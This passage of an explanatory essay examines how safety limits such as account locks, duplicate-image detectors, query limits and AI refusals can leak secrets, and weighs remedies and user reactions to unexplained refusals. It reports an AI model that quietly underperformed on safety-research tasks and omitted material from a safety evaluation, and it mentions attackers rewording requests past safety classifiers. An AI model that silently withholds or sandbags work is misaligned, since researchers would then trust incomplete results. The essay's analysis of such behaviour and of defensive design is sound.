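1. If the component can do its job without the secret, keep the secret out of it.
2. If it can't, look for a rule that ignores the secret and is still useful, and apply it to everyone.
3. If the rule has to use the secret, make every outcome look the same, including its timing and size.
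4. If some difference will remain visible, forbid the combination, provided that what each feature leaks alone is slow or harmless enough to accept.
5. If honest users need only approximate answers, add noise and set a limit on the total amount that the answers may reveal.
6. If none of these is enough, drop the feature.

A query limit can support any of these remedies, but it is a poor defence on its own when a single answer could do serious harm. The team should also ask the people whom a remedy would inconvenience. Employees may already ignore the search notice, in which case they would lose little if it were dropped, or they may depend on it every day.

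Whatever the team chooses, it should test the system again, because a remedy is often a new safety limit with its own visible decisions.

### How a shared log exposes other users

The clinic's account lock is a small example. OWASP recommends counting failed logins per account rather than per internet address, since an attacker can use many addresses. Everyone's failed attempts on an account then add to the same count. A stranger who sees the lock message after three wrong passwords instead of five can infer that someone else, probably the patient, has recently failed twice.

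Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that catches people trying to fool an image classifier with slightly altered versions of one picture. It keeps a much larger shared record, storing a fingerprint of every picture that any user submits. A fingerprint is a short code that stays nearly the same after small changes to the picture. The detector rejects any new picture whose fingerprint is close to a stored one.

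Suppose a clinic's app assesses photographs of skin conditions and uses a detector to reject any that have already been submitted. A man who found such a photograph on his partner's phone could upload it. A rejection would suggest that she had already sent it to the clinic.

This kind of check made no mistakes in the researchers' test on 2,000 pictures. It works better as an oracle the more accurate the detector is. An exact copy has the same fingerprint as the original, so the detector always recognises it. A mistake would occur only if two unrelated pictures had similar fingerprints, and the detector's designers had worked to make that rare because it would block honest users.

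A rejection shows only that someone submitted a similar picture, so not every rejection would identify a person. A rejected copy of a popular cartoon, for example, reveals almost nothing about anybody. Each test also adds the attacker's own copy to the log, which spoils a second attempt.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the detector could wait for a randomly chosen number of similar pictures before rejecting one, though they didn't test this. If it chose a number from 1 to 20 for each set of similar pictures, a single earlier upload would bring the attacker's first rejection forward by one place. The attacker could be sure whether that upload had happened in only one case in 20, when the rejection came at the earliest or latest possible point. But somebody trying to fool the classifier would get up to 20 attempts before the detector reacted, so the added privacy would come with weaker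 security.

Some tools that detect AI-written text also keep shared logs. One method stores everything a model writes, then searches the store for passages similar to a suspicious essay. Anyone who can use such a tool could also check whether the model had written a particular letter for somebody else. The method's developers acknowledged this, according to Debenedetti and colleagues.

Carlini and colleagues face the same problem when they consider a rate limit on how many times developers can use logit bias with any one prompt. Measuring a model's width requires at least that many logits for each prompt. If one query reveals at most five logits, 800 queries reveal at most 4,000, which is too few to measure a width of 4,096.

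If a provider set the query limit at a fifth of the model's width, an outsider could find the width by counting the permitted queries and multiplying by five. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that the limit must not depend on the width.

The provider would also have to remember every query and count all customers' queries together, since one person can open many accounts. Suppose an outsider guesses the hidden instructions that a clinic sends with every question to its chatbot, and submits the guess with a logit bias. If the API refuses this first attempt, other customers must already have used up the allowance for that prompt, which suggests that the guess was right. Carlini and colleagues, citing Debenedetti's group, warn that pooling queries this way could create significant privacy risks.

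A limit that counts only a user's own queries avoids this, because the user can predict when it will apply. The operator could verify each customer's identity to keep people from getting around the limit with multiple accounts. The operator would then know more about its customers, and people who can't or won't prove who they are would lose access.

### Should a limit explain itself?

Many designers try to reduce leaks by explaining less. OWASP recommends showing the same login error whether the password is wrong, the account doesn't exist or the account is locked. The University of Texas at Austin has a similar rule. Its *failed login provides no info* warns developers that the standard login form in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, displays "This account is inactive" when somebody enters the username of a disabled account.

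In *Security problem*, a WordPress user called d0rkpress complained that the publishing software's login page showed different messages for an unknown username and a wrong password. The developers closed the complaint as a duplicate of an earlier one.

OWASP also acknowledges that legitimate users may find a general error confusing and give up after several attempts, so a team can consider how critical the application and its data are when choosing a message. A recipe site might reasonably tell people that they have mistyped their username, while a clinic has more sensitive information to protect. Where a site needs specific messages, OWASP suggests adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs from testing usernames in bulk, though it wouldn't stop a neighbour from checking whether a particular person has an account.

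A site can send some explanations privately. For a forgotten password, OWASP recommends showing everyone the same message on the page and emailing a link only if the account exists. The clinic could handle its lock the same way, by showing a neutral message on the page and emailing the explanation to the patient. This protects her from strangers but not from a partner who reads her email.

The clinic could also keep the lock message and display it after five failures for any address, with or without an account. Patients would still get their explanation on the page, and the message would no longer show who was a patient. The site would have to keep counts for addresses that don't belong to its patients, and the shared count could still reveal somebody else's recent attempts.

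### What people make of unexplained refusals by AI

Experiments with AI systems confirm that people dislike bare refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans read an AI system's responses to 18 general questions. Some answers were true and some were false, and the system refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group.

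Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at an average of about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 among people who saw two refusals, but only to 1.4 among those who saw four, an increase small enough to be due to chance. People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated these answers as less accurate than true ones.

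Each reason was a stock phrase, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted. This is encouraging for designers because it suggests that an explanation can help without revealing anything about the particular case. But the researchers assigned the phrases themselves, so the improvement in satisfaction didn't depend on the reasons being true.

Neither refusals nor explanations significantly changed the average participant's overall opinion of the system, but participants who strongly disliked uncertainty gave lower ratings to the systems that refused. The refusals concerned gaps in knowledge rather than secrets or safety, and nobody needed the answers, so the study can't show how a patient or an employee would react.

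*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied refusals made for safety reasons. The study collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people, each of whom imagined having a harmless purpose for some requests and a harmful one for others. People rated flat refusals worst and refusals with a reason somewhat better, particularly for openness. The refusal they liked most was a vague reply that offered general information without mentioning that anything was withheld. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

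Zheng and colleagues recommend such replies, which they call partial compliance. Their evidence shows that people like these replies, but it doesn't show that people are better off, because participants rated each reply immediately and never had to act on it. Somebody who doesn't realise an answer is incomplete has no reason to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or complain.

OpenAI found a case of this in its own model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, the company first received complaints that the model's performance had quietly dropped in late August. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist for AI safety research tasks, compared with 16 percent for general capabilities tasks. The two sets of tasks may have differed in other ways, but OpenAI also found eight specific examples. In one, the model omitted a source describing violence from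 a safety evaluation.

OpenAI held that the model should have refused openly, because researchers might otherwise trust incomplete results. It found no evidence that the model had intended to deceive anyone, but it did find a grading tool that had favoured hidden refusals over open ones. This preference may not be typical, since Zheng and colleagues found that the reward models they tested, which score answers during training, often ranked vague replies low.

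Ordinary ChatGPT users have objected to silent limits too. CDR.cz's *OpenAI čelí kritice* reported in September 2025 that paying subscribers were angry that the service sometimes switched them to a more restricted model without warning. Nick Turley of OpenAI replied that the switching applied to single messages on sensitive and emotional subjects and was meant to protect vulnerable people.

### Silence without secrecy

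A safety limit can still leak information even if it gives no explanation. Copilot's filter could hide a suggestion without giving a reason, but researchers could still detect that it had done so by repeating a prompt. An attacker can run hundreds of tests and look for small differences, while an honest user asks once and has nothing to compare the answer with. A silent limit that still depends on the secret may therefore confuse honest users more than it hinders attackers.

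A response that doesn't vary with the secret protects it, and can still include an explanation. A useful test is whether somebody who didn't know the secret could have written the explanation in the same circumstances. For example, the hospital could publish its minimum group size and cite it in every refusal, as long as membership of the groups isn't secret. The reply could also name a person who is allowed to see the details and can correct a mistake.

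Sometimes the operator wants to hide the limit itself. OpenAI uses classifiers to detect signs of hacking in requests to its models. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company might send suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the older GPT-5.2 instead. It expected to flag some legitimate security work by mistake. Telling users about the switch would help an attacker reword a request until it got through. But if users aren't told, a security engineer might conclude that there is no flaw because the older model failed to find one.

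OpenAI chose to notify users, first in a test version of its command-line tool, and promised to add the notice elsewhere within days. For some newer models, OpenAI can temporarily suspend access for customers whose traffic looks suspicious, and their requests then return an error code that names the cyber policy.

People the classifiers flagged by mistake could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme described in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. This remedy doesn't require OpenAI to explain how the classifiers reached each decision. However, OpenAI acknowledged that joining might not suit everyone.
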